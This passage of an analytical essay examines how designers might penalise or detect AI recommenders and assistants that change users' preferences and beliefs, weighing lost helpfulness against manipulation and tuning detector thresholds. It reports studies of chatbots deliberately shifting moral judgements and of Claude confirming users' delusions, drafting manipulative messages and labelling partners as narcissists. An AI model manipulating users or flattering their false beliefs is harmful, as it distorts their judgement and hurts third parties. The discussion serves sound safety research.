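The reply is stronger for systems already in use than for new ones. Millions of people already use recommenders and assistants, and the designers of these systems have to choose some form of influence, but that doesn't show that any particular new product has to exist. But ParetoUD would also rule out much that people value outside software. A school can turn a child into an adult who wishes they had left at twelve, and a therapist's client may resent every session on some days. Since schools and therapy would also fail ParetoUD, failing it isn't by itself a strong reason to abandon an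 AI tutor.

Carroll and colleagues don't recommend permanent inaction either. They note that people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and they hope AI systems can do the same.

### Services that exist to change people

The loss is greatest where changing the user is the purpose of the service.

- A tutor succeeds if a pupil who would never have cared about algebra starts to enjoy it. With natural drift close to zero, the penalty falls on almost the whole improvement.
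- A therapy chatbot may have to lead a client such as Charlie to question thoughts that he currently endorses.
- Someone who wants to stop smoking will have moments of craving in which they would rather hear nothing from the app, and under ParetoUD those moments are enough to silence it.
- Someone with a false belief may build plans and tastes on it, so correcting the belief changes what they want.

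Kanwal and Tran report an example of the last kind from their own earlier research. Inaccurate folk theories affected which kinds of education students preferred, and their preferences changed when they learned the facts. Societies also shape some preferences deliberately. Kanwal and Tran mention teaching fairness and tolerance, and public-health campaigns against smoking, which treat the desire to smoke as partly a product of addiction and misinformation.

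### Conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs

The best-documented case of an AI changing people in a way most would call beneficial is almost the reverse of Bob's. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The participants explained what they believed and why, and the model responded with evidence against their particular reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later.

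The conversations also made people less inclined to believe unrelated conspiracy theories and changed what they intended to do about such theories, as Costello, Pennycook and Rand report in *Data from*, a correction archive for the study's data. Its abstract still gives the reduction in the belief under discussion as about 20%. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

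The study would be less reassuring if the AI's charm or a false air of neutrality explained its result. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested this with 2,193 American adults by removing possible causes one at a time. In the first of two experiments, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4 and rated it again. One group was told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and another that the conversation was a debate. For other groups, the researchers instructed the model to inform rather than persuade, to keep its answers short, or to persuade without evidence or reasoning.

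Only the last instruction substantially reduced the effect. Telling people about the AI's aim or halving the length of its answers didn't weaken it much. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, a single tailored message worked about as well as a conversation. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, which let the researchers check that extreme ratings weren't just drifting back towards the middle.

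In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues also found that short conversations reduced belief in ideas that have persisted for centuries. Pennycook, Costello and Rand took part in all three studies, so confirmation by unconnected teams would be useful. In the 2024 and 2026 studies, the AI argued against whatever conspiracy theories participants named. Some conspiracies are real, and an assistant that used the same method to talk people out of believing in those would do harm.

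### What a drift penalty would have done

Suppose a participant begins at 80 on the 100-point scale and ends at 64, a fall of 20%. If they would have stayed at 80 without the conversation, the induced shift is 16 points. At the running example's penalty strength of 0.5 per point, the assistant loses 8 points. Policy A incurs the same penalty when it pushes people 16 points beyond their natural drift, so the objective penalises correcting a false belief as much as the manipulation it was meant to prevent.

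An assistant that agreed with the participant would leave the rating near 80 and incur almost no penalty. If people give higher scores to answers that support their views, agreeing would also increase task value. The penalty would then favour flattery over evidence, even if the forecast were perfect.

A designer could apply the penalty only to preferences and exempt beliefs. This would only partly help, because the 2024 conversations also changed what people intended to do. The designer could instead change the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor rather than with no intervention. For conspiracy beliefs, the equivalent would be a well-informed friend. Costello and colleagues think humans might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, the assistant would shift beliefs about as much as such a friend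 would, and it would receive little or no penalty.

This resembles the 2022 recommender paper's ideal baseline of people who have digested all the available content. But designers who are confident that well-informed people would agree with them could use it to excuse almost any persuasion.

The experiments suggest that a rule could restrict how an assistant influences people instead of how far it moves them. It could require the assistant to disclose that it is trying to change someone's mind and to rely on evidence that the person can check. Costello and colleagues found that disclosure and a purely informative style left most of the benefit intact, so such a rule might reduce helpfulness only slightly here. Kanwal and Tran propose a related constraint that a system may not, on average, increase a person's factual errors about matters that affect their preferences. This constraint does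 not cover moral disagreements, and it would have allowed these conversations. Neither rule would stop an assistant from misleading people with a selection of true facts, and disclosure may do more harm to services that depend on warmth or encouragement.

### Inaction also shapes people

The penalty gives inaction an influence score of zero by definition, but a recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues counted showing ordinary news as inaction, reasoning that a recommender based on upvotes would probably do this by default. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary, and a different default would have given a different policy the score of zero.

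An assistant's refusal to answer can also affect people. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory and gets no answer about it still has the websites and friends that persuaded them. Someone who asks for help with gambling and is politely refused may conclude that no help is available. Kanwal and Tran accept a no-intervention baseline as a way to limit manipulation, but consider it insufficient when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination.

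A penalty that exempts inaction reflects the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. The penalty is easiest to defend when a feed influences people who never asked for that. When users come to a service for help changing, its designer can hardly treat leaving them unchanged as neutral.

### Measuring the loss

Lost engagement is a poor measure of the helpfulness lost to caution. The penalty in the 2022 simulation reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, but some of that engagement had depended on shifting users' tastes. Similarly, in the running example, if natural drift is 4 points, replacing A with inaction lowers task value by 7, but the platform could get A's extra value over B only by manipulating people. The 4-point difference in task value between B and inaction is a better estimate of the useful service lost.

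A designer can measure the loss of helpfulness more directly by tracking the outcome the service is meant to improve, such as test results for a tutor, months without a cigarette for an app that helps people quit, or the accuracy of people's beliefs. A trial would randomly assign people to the assistant with the penalty, the assistant without it, or a conversation on an unrelated subject. Suppose belief in a false claim falls by 4 points in the first group, 16 in the second and 1 in the third. Subtracting the third group's 1-point fall leaves a benefit of 3 points with the penalty and 15 without it, so the penalty removes 80% of the benefit.

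Such trials don't need to be large when the effect is strong. Costello and colleagues calculated that about 350 people with the standard conversation and 150 with an altered one would give them an 80% chance of detecting that the effect had halved. The designer should measure again after some months, since a penalty might only slow a change that would happen anyway. The analysis should also include people who stop using the assistant, because losing them by being unhelpful is one of the harms of caution.

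A cheaper test is to give the assistant a fixed set of false claims and count how often it offers relevant evidence against them. Because evidence accounted for most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs, a drop in this count may be a reasonable early warning of lost benefit. The count would be less informative about tutoring or therapy, where much of the benefit may come from practice and trust built over many sessions.

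Either test also needs a version in which the operator instructs the assistant to promote a false belief, followed by an honest explanation to participants. A good safeguard would remove much more of the harm than of the benefit. A penalty that removed 80% of both would only have made the assistant less persuasive.

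## Setting the strength of the penalty

A randomised trial can show how much harm and how much benefit a penalty removes at one strength, but the designer still has to choose the strength. At any realistic strength, the penalty will miss some manipulation and block some legitimate change, so the choice depends on how often each error would occur and how much harm it would do.

### What λ can correct

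In the running example, if the designer correctly forecasts a natural drift of 4 points, policy A scores 10 − 16λ, policy B scores 7 − 2λ and inaction scores 3. B scores highest at any λ between about 0.21 and 2, so the designer has plenty of room for error in choosing λ.

If the designer wrongly forecasts a drift of 18, A scores 10 − 2λ and B scores 7 − 12λ. A now beats B at every λ, so no penalty strength makes the platform choose B. The platform chooses A until λ passes 3.5, and then does nothing. The designer therefore has to fix the forecast before setting the penalty.

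With a good forecast, λ is a price per point of departure from natural drift. Suppose a fraction *p* of those points come from manipulation, which does *m* of harm per point. The rest come from welcome changes, which bring a benefit of *w* per point that the task value leaves out. The average harm per point is then

λ = p·m − (1 − p)·w

With *p* at 0.4, *m* at 2 and *w* at 0.5, λ is 0.5, as in the running example. For a tutoring service, *p* might be only 0.05. λ would then be −0.375, so a penalty on departure would do more harm than good. A company that runs both a news feed and a tutor shouldn't use the same λ for both.

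### When to flag an interaction

A designer can also leave the trained system alone and use a detector to flag individual interactions, which the platform then blocks or rewrites. Suppose the detector puts the probability of manipulation at *p*. Blocking the interaction has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_block, where c_block is the cost of blocking a legitimate change. Letting it through has an expected cost of p × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of missing a manipulation. Blocking is cheaper when p × c_miss is greater than (1 − p) × c_block, or

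p > c_block / (c_block + c_miss)

If missing manipulation is as bad as a wrongful block, the platform should intervene when manipulation is more likely than not. If missing it is 19 times as bad, the platform should intervene when the probability of manipulation is above 5%.

The rule works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate, meaning that about one in twenty of the interactions it rates at 5% are manipulative. The rule also assumes that blocking prevents the harm. If half the users would find the same content elsewhere, blocking avoids only half of c_miss, and the threshold in the second case rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

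### Ten thousand interactions

Suppose 1% of 10,000 interactions are manipulative. A strict setting catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the non-manipulative ones, while a lenient setting catches 70% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Setting | Manipulation caught | Manipulation missed | Legitimate changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flagging | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Lenient | 70 | 30 | 99 |
| Strict | 90 | 10 | 495 |
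| Block everything | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |

Moving from the lenient to the strict setting prevents 20 misses but adds 396 wrongful blocks, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 396 ÷ 20 = 19.8 times as bad as a wrongful block. The rule for single interactions gives the same ratio. The strict setting flags 416 more interactions, of which 20, or 4.8%, are manipulative, and 4.8% is the rule's threshold when a miss is 19.8 times as bad. The lenient setting is better than no flagging if a miss is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful block. Blocking everything is better than the strict setting only if a miss is more than about 940 times as bad.

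These figures depend heavily on the *base rate*, the share of interactions that are manipulative. If the base rate is *b* and the detector's accuracy stays the same, the strict setting is better when the cost ratio exceeds

(1 − b)/b × (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 0.2 × (1 − b)/b

A miss has to be only 1.8 times as bad as a block when the base rate is 10%, but about 200 times as bad when it is 0.1%.

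### How common harmful influence is

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or to lead the user to act against their own values. Language models rated each conversation, and the researchers read summaries rather than the conversations themselves.

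The most common severe form was reality distortion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their values.

The rates varied by subject. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness. It appeared in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. The table applies the example's detector to some of these rates.

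| Base rate | Source of the rate | Cost ratio above which strict is better | Share of strict flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | 2.3 | 61% |
| 5% | Moderate or severe potential, health and wellness | 3.8 | 49% |
| 1% | The example | 19.8 | 15% |
| 0.076% | Severe reality distortion potential, all subjects | 263 | 1.4% |
| 0.048% | Signs of an adopted distorted belief, all subjects | 416 | 0.9% |

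A strict setting could therefore suit conversations about relationships but be a poor choice for the whole service. However, a miss in the fourth row would usually be more severe than one in the first.

None of these rates measures manipulation. In most of the conversations with reality distortion potential, users sought confirmation of something they already believed and the assistant gave it, which required no aim of its own. But Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't detect influence that builds up over months. They think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because many users who regret following the assistant's advice never go back and say so.

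The base rate may also change. In more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe potential became more common. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed. Whatever the cause, a threshold that suits one year's conversations may be wrong for the next.

### How accurate the detectors are

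The same study gives some evidence about detectors. A human labeller rated 50 conversations on seven four-level scales, from none to severe. Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did the main analysis, gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 cases and came within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is a loose standard for setting a threshold. If the platform blocks anything rated moderate or above, it will wrongly block a mild case that the detector rates as moderate, even though that rating is within one level.

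The rule for flagging depends on the detector's false-alarm rate, and 50 conversations are too few to establish that the rate is low. A detector that raised no false alarms in 50 harmless conversations might still raise them in almost 6% of such conversations. A rate of only 0.076% would be enough to produce the entire figure that Sharma and colleagues report for severe reality distortion potential. Their narrow error margins account for the sampling of conversations but not for the detector's mistakes. They describe their results as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement.

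A cheaper model had first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant. In a check on 5,000 rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those in which the main detector would have found moderate or severe potential. Any platform that screens this way to save money will miss such conversations in addition to those the main detector itself misses.

Designers also have to avoid using the share of flagged interactions as the base rate. In the 10,000 interactions, the strict setting flags 5.85%, although only 1% are manipulative. A designer who mistook 5.85% for the base rate would conclude that the strict setting is better whenever a miss costs more than 3.2 times as much as a block, when the correct figure is 19.8. If the detector's accuracy is known, the designer can recover the true rate:

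b = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, that is (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1%. When manipulation is rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the corrected estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate were actually 5.5% rather than 5%, the same calculation would give about 0.4%.

### What the costs should include

How long an error lasts can matter more than how bad it is at any moment. Suppose a missed manipulation does a user 2 points of harm a month for five years, 120 points in total, while a wrongful block does 3 points a month. If users can appeal and get the block lifted within a month, the missed manipulation does 40 times as much harm as the block, and the strict setting is better. If lifting the block takes ten months, the ratio falls to 4 and the lenient setting is better. A quick appeals process therefore makes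 a strict setting easier to justify. The effects of some manipulation may also persist after it stops, as in the experiment on X, where switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on.

If each error affects only one person, increasing the number of users multiplies missed cases and false alarms equally, so their relative harm stays the same. Scale matters more when many errors push in the same direction. A feed that shifts a million voters slightly towards one party does a kind of harm that a million unrelated shifts in musical taste do not. The absolute numbers can still help in planning. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 76,000 have severe reality distortion potential. In the example, the strict setting would catch about 15,000 more of these than the lenient one, but would also wrongly flag about 4 million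 more conversations.

Both errors can harm vulnerable people more. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and potential for harm and signs of actual harm were generally more common among more vulnerable users. This favours a stricter setting for these users. But someone in a crisis also loses more when an assistant refuses to help, and the platform would have to infer from private conversations who is vulnerable.

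Some of the harm falls on people who never used the system. Sharma and colleagues describe assistants that wrote users' romantic messages word for word, including manipulative tactics, and that labelled users' partners as narcissists based only on the user's description. The operator loses revenue when wrongful blocks drive users away, but may lose nothing when a manipulated user stays. If the operator sets c_block and c_miss based on its own finances, the penalty will probably be too lenient.

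Many errors also go unreported. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Only about 29% of users gave negative feedback on any video, and 60% of those did so for fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Reporting a video took several steps, and some users let a video pass the first time they saw it but reported it on a later viewing.

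People are especially unlikely to complain about influence that has worked. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, partly because many of these users had expressed regret. Wrongful blocks can also go unreported, since someone whose feed never includes jazz has no reason to complain that it is missing.

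### A cap on misses or a weighted sum

With a *weighted sum*, the designer minimises c_miss times the number of misses plus c_block times the number of wrongful blocks. With a *hard cap*, the designer fixes a maximum for misses, then chooses the setting within that limit that blocks the fewest legitimate changes. *Understanding or Manipulation* favours the hard-cap approach, with recommenders optimising their usual objective subject to a constraint on manipulation. It also proposes two measures that a designer could constrain, a manipulation score and a preference-shift score.

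With a cap, the designer doesn't have to decide how many blocked lessons are as bad as one manipulated pupil. An auditor can easily check the cap, and an operator can't weaken it by arguing that engagement has become more valuable. It also fits the view that people have a claim not to be manipulated, and that benefits to others can't cancel this claim.

A designer who caps misses still implicitly decides how bad a miss is compared with a wrongful block. Suppose the platform may miss at most 10% of manipulation. The strict setting then passes and the lenient one fails, whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 8%, choosing the strict setting treats a miss as at least 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful block, which few people would dispute. At 0.076%, it treats a miss as at least 263 times as bad. The designer may believe that, but should decide it deliberately. A platform can also meet any cap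 on misses by blocking everything, so it needs to report its wrongful blocks too.

The two approaches can lead to different policies even when they use the same facts. Suppose natural drift is 4 points and an engineer proposes a compromise between A and B, with a task value of 8 and a departure of 8 points. The compromise beats A only if λ is above 0.25 and beats B only if λ is below about 0.17, so no value of λ selects it. A cap of 10 points on departure selects the compromise, because the cap rules out A, and B has a lower task value.

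It seems sensible to cap the gravest harms, such as encouraging a delusion, and to use a weighted sum for the rest. People can often agree on a limit for grave harms without agreeing on how much weight to give them. A cap on milder influence that was strict enough to have an effect would probably block too much that users want.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A designer who adopts a cap needs evidence that the chosen threshold will meet it on new cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that requires no assumptions about the form of the data's distribution. The designer collects *n* labelled examples and calculates the average loss R̂(t) at each threshold *t*, where a higher *t* means a more cautious setting. If B is the largest possible loss and α is the cap, the designer uses the smallest *t* for which

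(n × R̂(t) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B amounts to assuming that the next case will go as badly as possible, so the expected loss on that case is at most α.

For manipulation, the examples would be known manipulative interactions, with a loss of 1 for each one the detector misses. With 100 examples and a cap of 10%, the designer can accept any threshold that misses nine or fewer. To find 100 examples at a base rate of 1%, people would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen interactions, or about 130,000 at a base rate of 0.076%. Taking the examples from interactions the detector has already flagged would require much less labelling, but it would leave out the manipulative interactions that the detector misses.

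The guarantee applies to the average over all cases and all samples of examples. In a test on images of growths in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% cap on the share of each growth that the method missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, which means that many splits exceeded the cap. The average can also meet the cap when the method works badly for one group. If one manipulated user in ten is vulnerable, a detector could miss the manipulation of half of the vulnerable users and 5% of the others and still meet a 10% cap.

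*IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims out of the answers of vision-language models, uses a stricter guarantee. It chooses the least cautious threshold whose upper confidence limit on the error rate meets the target, so the error rate stays within the target with high probability, not just on average. With 1,000 examples and 90% confidence, this type of limit would require an observed miss rate of about 6.6% or less to guarantee a true rate of at most 10%. With 100 examples, no threshold would pass, though tighter limits exist for simple yes-or-no errors.

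These methods may not change the chosen threshold much. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024), they often give nearly the same result as picking a threshold on held-out data when the sample is moderately large, and their main benefit is the formal guarantee. Taking the cap into account during training may help more. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduced false alarms in tumour images by 23–42% on average while keeping the guarantee on misses. A similar improvement in detecting manipulation would mean fewer wrongful blocks at the same cap.

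De Toni and colleagues apply conformal risk control to recommendations. They limit the expected share of videos that a user will flag as unwanted. To do this, they remove some videos and replace them with safe ones the user has watched before. However, the guarantee only covers what users flag, and users often don't flag the influence that works best on them.

Raising λ could make the penalty miss more cases of influence, because each new value means training a new system, and that system might find a kind of influence that the penalty measures badly. With a detector, by contrast, a stricter threshold never increases misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee can fail completely if the loss doesn't fall steadily as the parameter increases.

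Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that the method still nearly works if the designer chooses from a short list of values and has enough data. For a list of *m* values and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the cap by at most

√(log(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n log(2m)))

For ten values of λ, this margin is about 4.5 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.4 with 10,000. To keep the miss rate below 10%, the designer would aim for 5.5% with 1,000 examples or 8.6% with 10,000. The true miss rate at the strictest λ on the list must also meet that lower target.

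The result, as Aldirawi and colleagues state it, uses the loss for each example at every value on the list. A real user can't go through ten versions of a recommender, so the designer would have to simulate the users. The guarantee would then apply to users who behave like the simulated ones, and it would fail if the preference-dynamics model were wrong. Both papers extend their methods to cases where new data differ from the examples, but the designer has to know or estimate how they differ.

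### Tuning λ across several models

A designer can test for that weakness by training the system under one plausible model of preference change and scoring it under the others. When Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders inside their learned model, the one without a penalty had a total score of 7.17 by that model's estimate, but its true score was 3.36. Outside a simulation the true score is unknown, and the best available substitute is the score under another model that fits the records about as well.

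The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down a range for c_miss / c_block before seeing any results, so that the results can't influence it.
2. Choose about ten values of λ, spread widely enough that the lowest barely restrains the system and the highest nearly stops it. (With the penalty of Carroll and colleagues, the strengths must not add up to more than 1.)
3. Train a system for each λ under each plausible model.
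4. Score every system under the models that did not train it, and record missed manipulation, blocked legitimate change and lost task value separately.
5. Discard any setting that another setting beats on all three measures, then apply the cap or the cost ratio to the rest.
6. Release the chosen system to a small group, with a holdout for comparison, and revise.

With ten values of λ and three models, this takes 30 training runs and 60 cross-model scores. That is feasible for a small recommender but might require too much compute for a large language model, whose designers could tune a detector's threshold instead.

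In the running example, the third step gives these policies:

| λ | Trained with a drift of 4 | Trained with a drift of 10 | Trained with a drift of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | A | A |
| 0.3 | B | A | A |
| 0.75 | B | B | A |
| 1.5 | B | Inaction | A |
| 4 | Inaction | Inaction | Inaction |

Scored under the other models, A pushes users 16 points too far if the true drift is 4, and B leaves them 12 points short if it is 18. Between the extremes, the choice of training model affects the outcome as much as λ does. A designer who varied λ only under a drift of 18 would see A in every row but the last and might conclude that A is safe.

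Recording the errors separately also lets a designer check whether a single λ is adequate. The running example penalises pushing users a point too far as much as leaving them a point short. A designer who considers the push worse could set λ to 1 for each point too far and 0.25 for each point short. With the earlier probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for the three drifts, B would still have an expected score of 5.2, but A's would fall from 3.6 to −2.8. That gap is large enough that moderate changes in the probabilities wouldn't reverse the choice.

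The cross-model test won't reveal a mistake that all the models share, so the procedure ends with a holdout. If the holdout's drift differs from the forecast, the designer should correct the forecast and repeat the sweep rather than adjust λ to compensate.

Complaints help the platform discover kinds of error that nobody had thought of, but they are a poor guide to how common each kind is. Suppose users report half of all wrongful blocks and one in twenty missed manipulations. Under the lenient setting, the platform would receive about 50 complaints about blocks and one or two about manipulation, although there would actually be 99 wrongful blocks and 30 missed manipulations. If the platform relaxed the penalty whenever complaints about blocks outnumbered complaints about manipulation, it would keep relaxing the penalty.

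To count misses, people have to review interactions that nobody flagged or complained about. Under the strict setting, 10 of the 9,415 unflagged interactions are manipulative, so a reviewer who read 500 at random would find about 0.5 of them on average. Reviewers can find more by sampling heavily from interactions that scored just below the threshold. To estimate the total number of misses, they also need to sample some interactions with low scores and weight the results to reflect how they chose the sample.

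### Counting the same caution twice

Designers who don't trust the forecast may respond by both raising λ and designing for the worst case over a wide ambiguity set. Either precaution can be reasonable alone, but the two together can be excessive. Suppose the best estimate of natural drift is 4 points, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. The table gives B's score, which must exceed the 3 points for inaction for the platform to offer any service.

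| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of exactly 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Lowest score for any drift from 2 to 6 | 5 | 1 |

Neither precaution alone rules out B, but the two together do, even though B moves users at most 4 points from natural drift in every case. An inflated c_miss, a cap set lower than necessary or a detector tuned to over-report can also add caution, particularly if different teams are responsible for each.

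To avoid this, the designer can set λ from the harm that one point of departure would do if the forecast were exactly right, and account for doubts about the forecast only through the ambiguity set or the posterior. If the platform then does nothing, the designer can rerun the calculation with the single best forecast. If the platform now chooses B, as it does here at λ = 1.5, uncertainty about drift caused the inaction. If it still does nothing, the designer should re-examine the estimate of harm used to set λ.

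## Judging changes by what users endorse

No penalty strength helps the cook who wants to like mushrooms, because the recipe app causes the whole change. Ashton and Franklin propose judging a change by the person's *endorsement* instead, meaning their approval of the change in their own preferences. Under this standard, an endorsed change is acceptable even if the system caused all of it. The designer then has to decide when to ask for approval, and how far to trust an answer that the system may have influenced.

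### Preferences about preferences

Suppose a feed raises two people's interest in poker by 16 points more than natural drift would have. One wants to play well enough to join a weekly game with friends, and the other has been trying to give up gambling. A penalty on departures from natural drift treats the two changes alike. Ashton and Franklin conclude that a designer can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones only by learning users' *meta-preferences*, which are their preferences about their own preferences or about how those preferences change.

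Someone may welcome a taste for poker that is ruining them, so the poker case doesn't show that approval is enough. A designer might also want to know about the person's debts.

Ashton and Franklin distinguish three kinds of preference that a designer would need to learn:

| What the preference is about | Example | How a system could go against it |
|---|---|---|
| A preference the person has now | Enjoying a film but wishing one didn't | Treating every click as a sign of what the person values |
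| What the person will prefer in future | Wanting to like mushrooms | Causing an unwanted change, or preventing a wanted one |
| The means by which preferences change | Being glad to learn by experience but not to be manipulated | Producing a wanted change by unacceptable means |

Someone may feel guilty about a pleasure and still not want to lose it. A recommender that tried to rid everyone of their guilty pleasures would therefore go against what many of them want.

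The third kind matters even when the person likes the result. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it produces. Ashton and Franklin add that people may know exactly how a system is influencing them without having given it permission.

Meta-preferences are useful as a standard partly because they tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences. In Ashton and Franklin's example, passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants to eat, but not their wish to be healthy. But a chronic illness might change both.

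Carroll and colleagues suggest adding meta-preferences to their 2024 model by letting the state a person evaluates from also score a move to another state. This could separate the otherwise identical cases of Bob and Diana. Suppose the original Bob scores becoming a conspiracy theorist at −150, while the tired Diana scores becoming energetic at +150. The first showing of conspiracy content then scores −250 by the original Bob's standards. The first nudge scores 50 by the tired Diana's standards, compared with 10 for leaving her on the couch.

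### From second-order desires to preference pollution

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in 1971. He argued that people have *second-order desires*, which are desires about which desires to have. An addict, for example, may hate craving a drug or be glad to crave it. Franklin and colleagues apply the distinction to people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and want to be rid of them.

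Frankfurt was concerned much more with whether people identify with their desires than with how they acquired them. A system that turned its users into contented addicts would therefore pass a test based only on whether they approve of their present desires. A test that also considered users' preferences about how their desires are changed could detect such a system, provided that the system hadn't changed those preferences too.

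In *Preference Pollution* (2001), the economist David George used second-order desires to criticise markets, arguing that they are good at supplying what people want but bad at giving them the wants they would like to have. A company that creates a craving for a snack profits from every sale without having to compensate customers who would rather not have the craving. A company that earns money from each click on its recommendations has the same incentive, because a click on something the user would rather not want earns as much as any other.

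Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) made a similar complaint when they compared a news feed they had curated with one that maximised engagement. They doubted that engagement-based algorithms captured their genuine preferences, and some thought such a feed reduced people to narrow profiles drawn from a few interactions. However, they were judging the content of the feeds rather than any change in themselves.

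### Approval before a change

A designer can ask for approval at several points, and the person knows different things at each:

| When the designer asks | What the person can judge | Why the answer may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system has any influence | Whether the predicted change fits their present values | They may not understand what the change would be like |
| During use | What the system is showing them now | They may be tired, tempted or already influenced |
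| Soon afterwards | What the change is like | The influence may have produced the approval |
| After a break from the system | Whether they still approve without its influence | The effects may outlast the break |

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone's preferences and ask their permission before showing it. They compare this to film classifications, which warn viewers about a film's content so they can avoid it, but don't predict how it would affect a particular viewer.

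The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on *transformative experience* (2014) shows why such permission may not be informed. Someone deciding whether to have a first child can't fully learn from any description what parenthood will be like for them, and becoming a parent may also change what they care about. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* applies the point to AI assistants, which mostly can't know what such an experience would be like for a user either. It warns that an assistant that anchors people to their present values may prevent experiences that help them grow.

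Paul suggests that people in this position can decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. A user could similarly agree to explore unfamiliar music or ideas without knowing where that would lead. But someone who agrees to an open-ended exploration hasn't approved any particular result, so the operator can't cite the agreement to justify whatever happens.

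Most changes caused by a feed are easier to understand than parenthood, but they happen too gradually for a warning on each item to help. If each video raises someone's interest in a topic by 0.02 points, 800 videos raise it by 16 points. A person might reasonably approve each video but object to the total change, so the designer has to ask about the whole course of change.

### Approval after a change

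Asking users after their preferences have changed avoids Paul's problem, since they now know what the new preferences are like. But the assistant that soothed Alice out of her diet would pass this test, because by then she is content and endorses what it did.

Evidence from real conversations suggests that users' later approval is a better test for some kinds of influence than for others. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 instances in which users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. These users frequently regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In another 50 or so instances, users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs and acted on them. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. This is probably because the users who sent messages could still judge them by values that hadn't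 changed, while the others judged the assistant by beliefs it had encouraged.

The researchers found no cases in which an assistant had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgements. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm in the same conversation, which is unlikely if the user's values have changed.

An experiment with a chatbot shows how ratings can miss a change in moral judgement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. One example was a manager who promotes a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral discussion. The first chatbot argued for leniency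 if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

Forty-seven participants returned about two weeks later. When the chatbot argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, the average rating of 26 participants rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings after the neutral conversations didn't change significantly. The persuasive chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, so extreme ratings could have moved in the same direction by chance, but Teng and colleagues report ruling this out with further analyses.

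Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, but the similar ratings are weak evidence of this. The paper doesn't report asking participants whether they had noticed the attempt or approved of the change, and a study of 53 people could miss a small difference in ratings. Still, a company that monitored only such ratings would have seen no reason to investigate.

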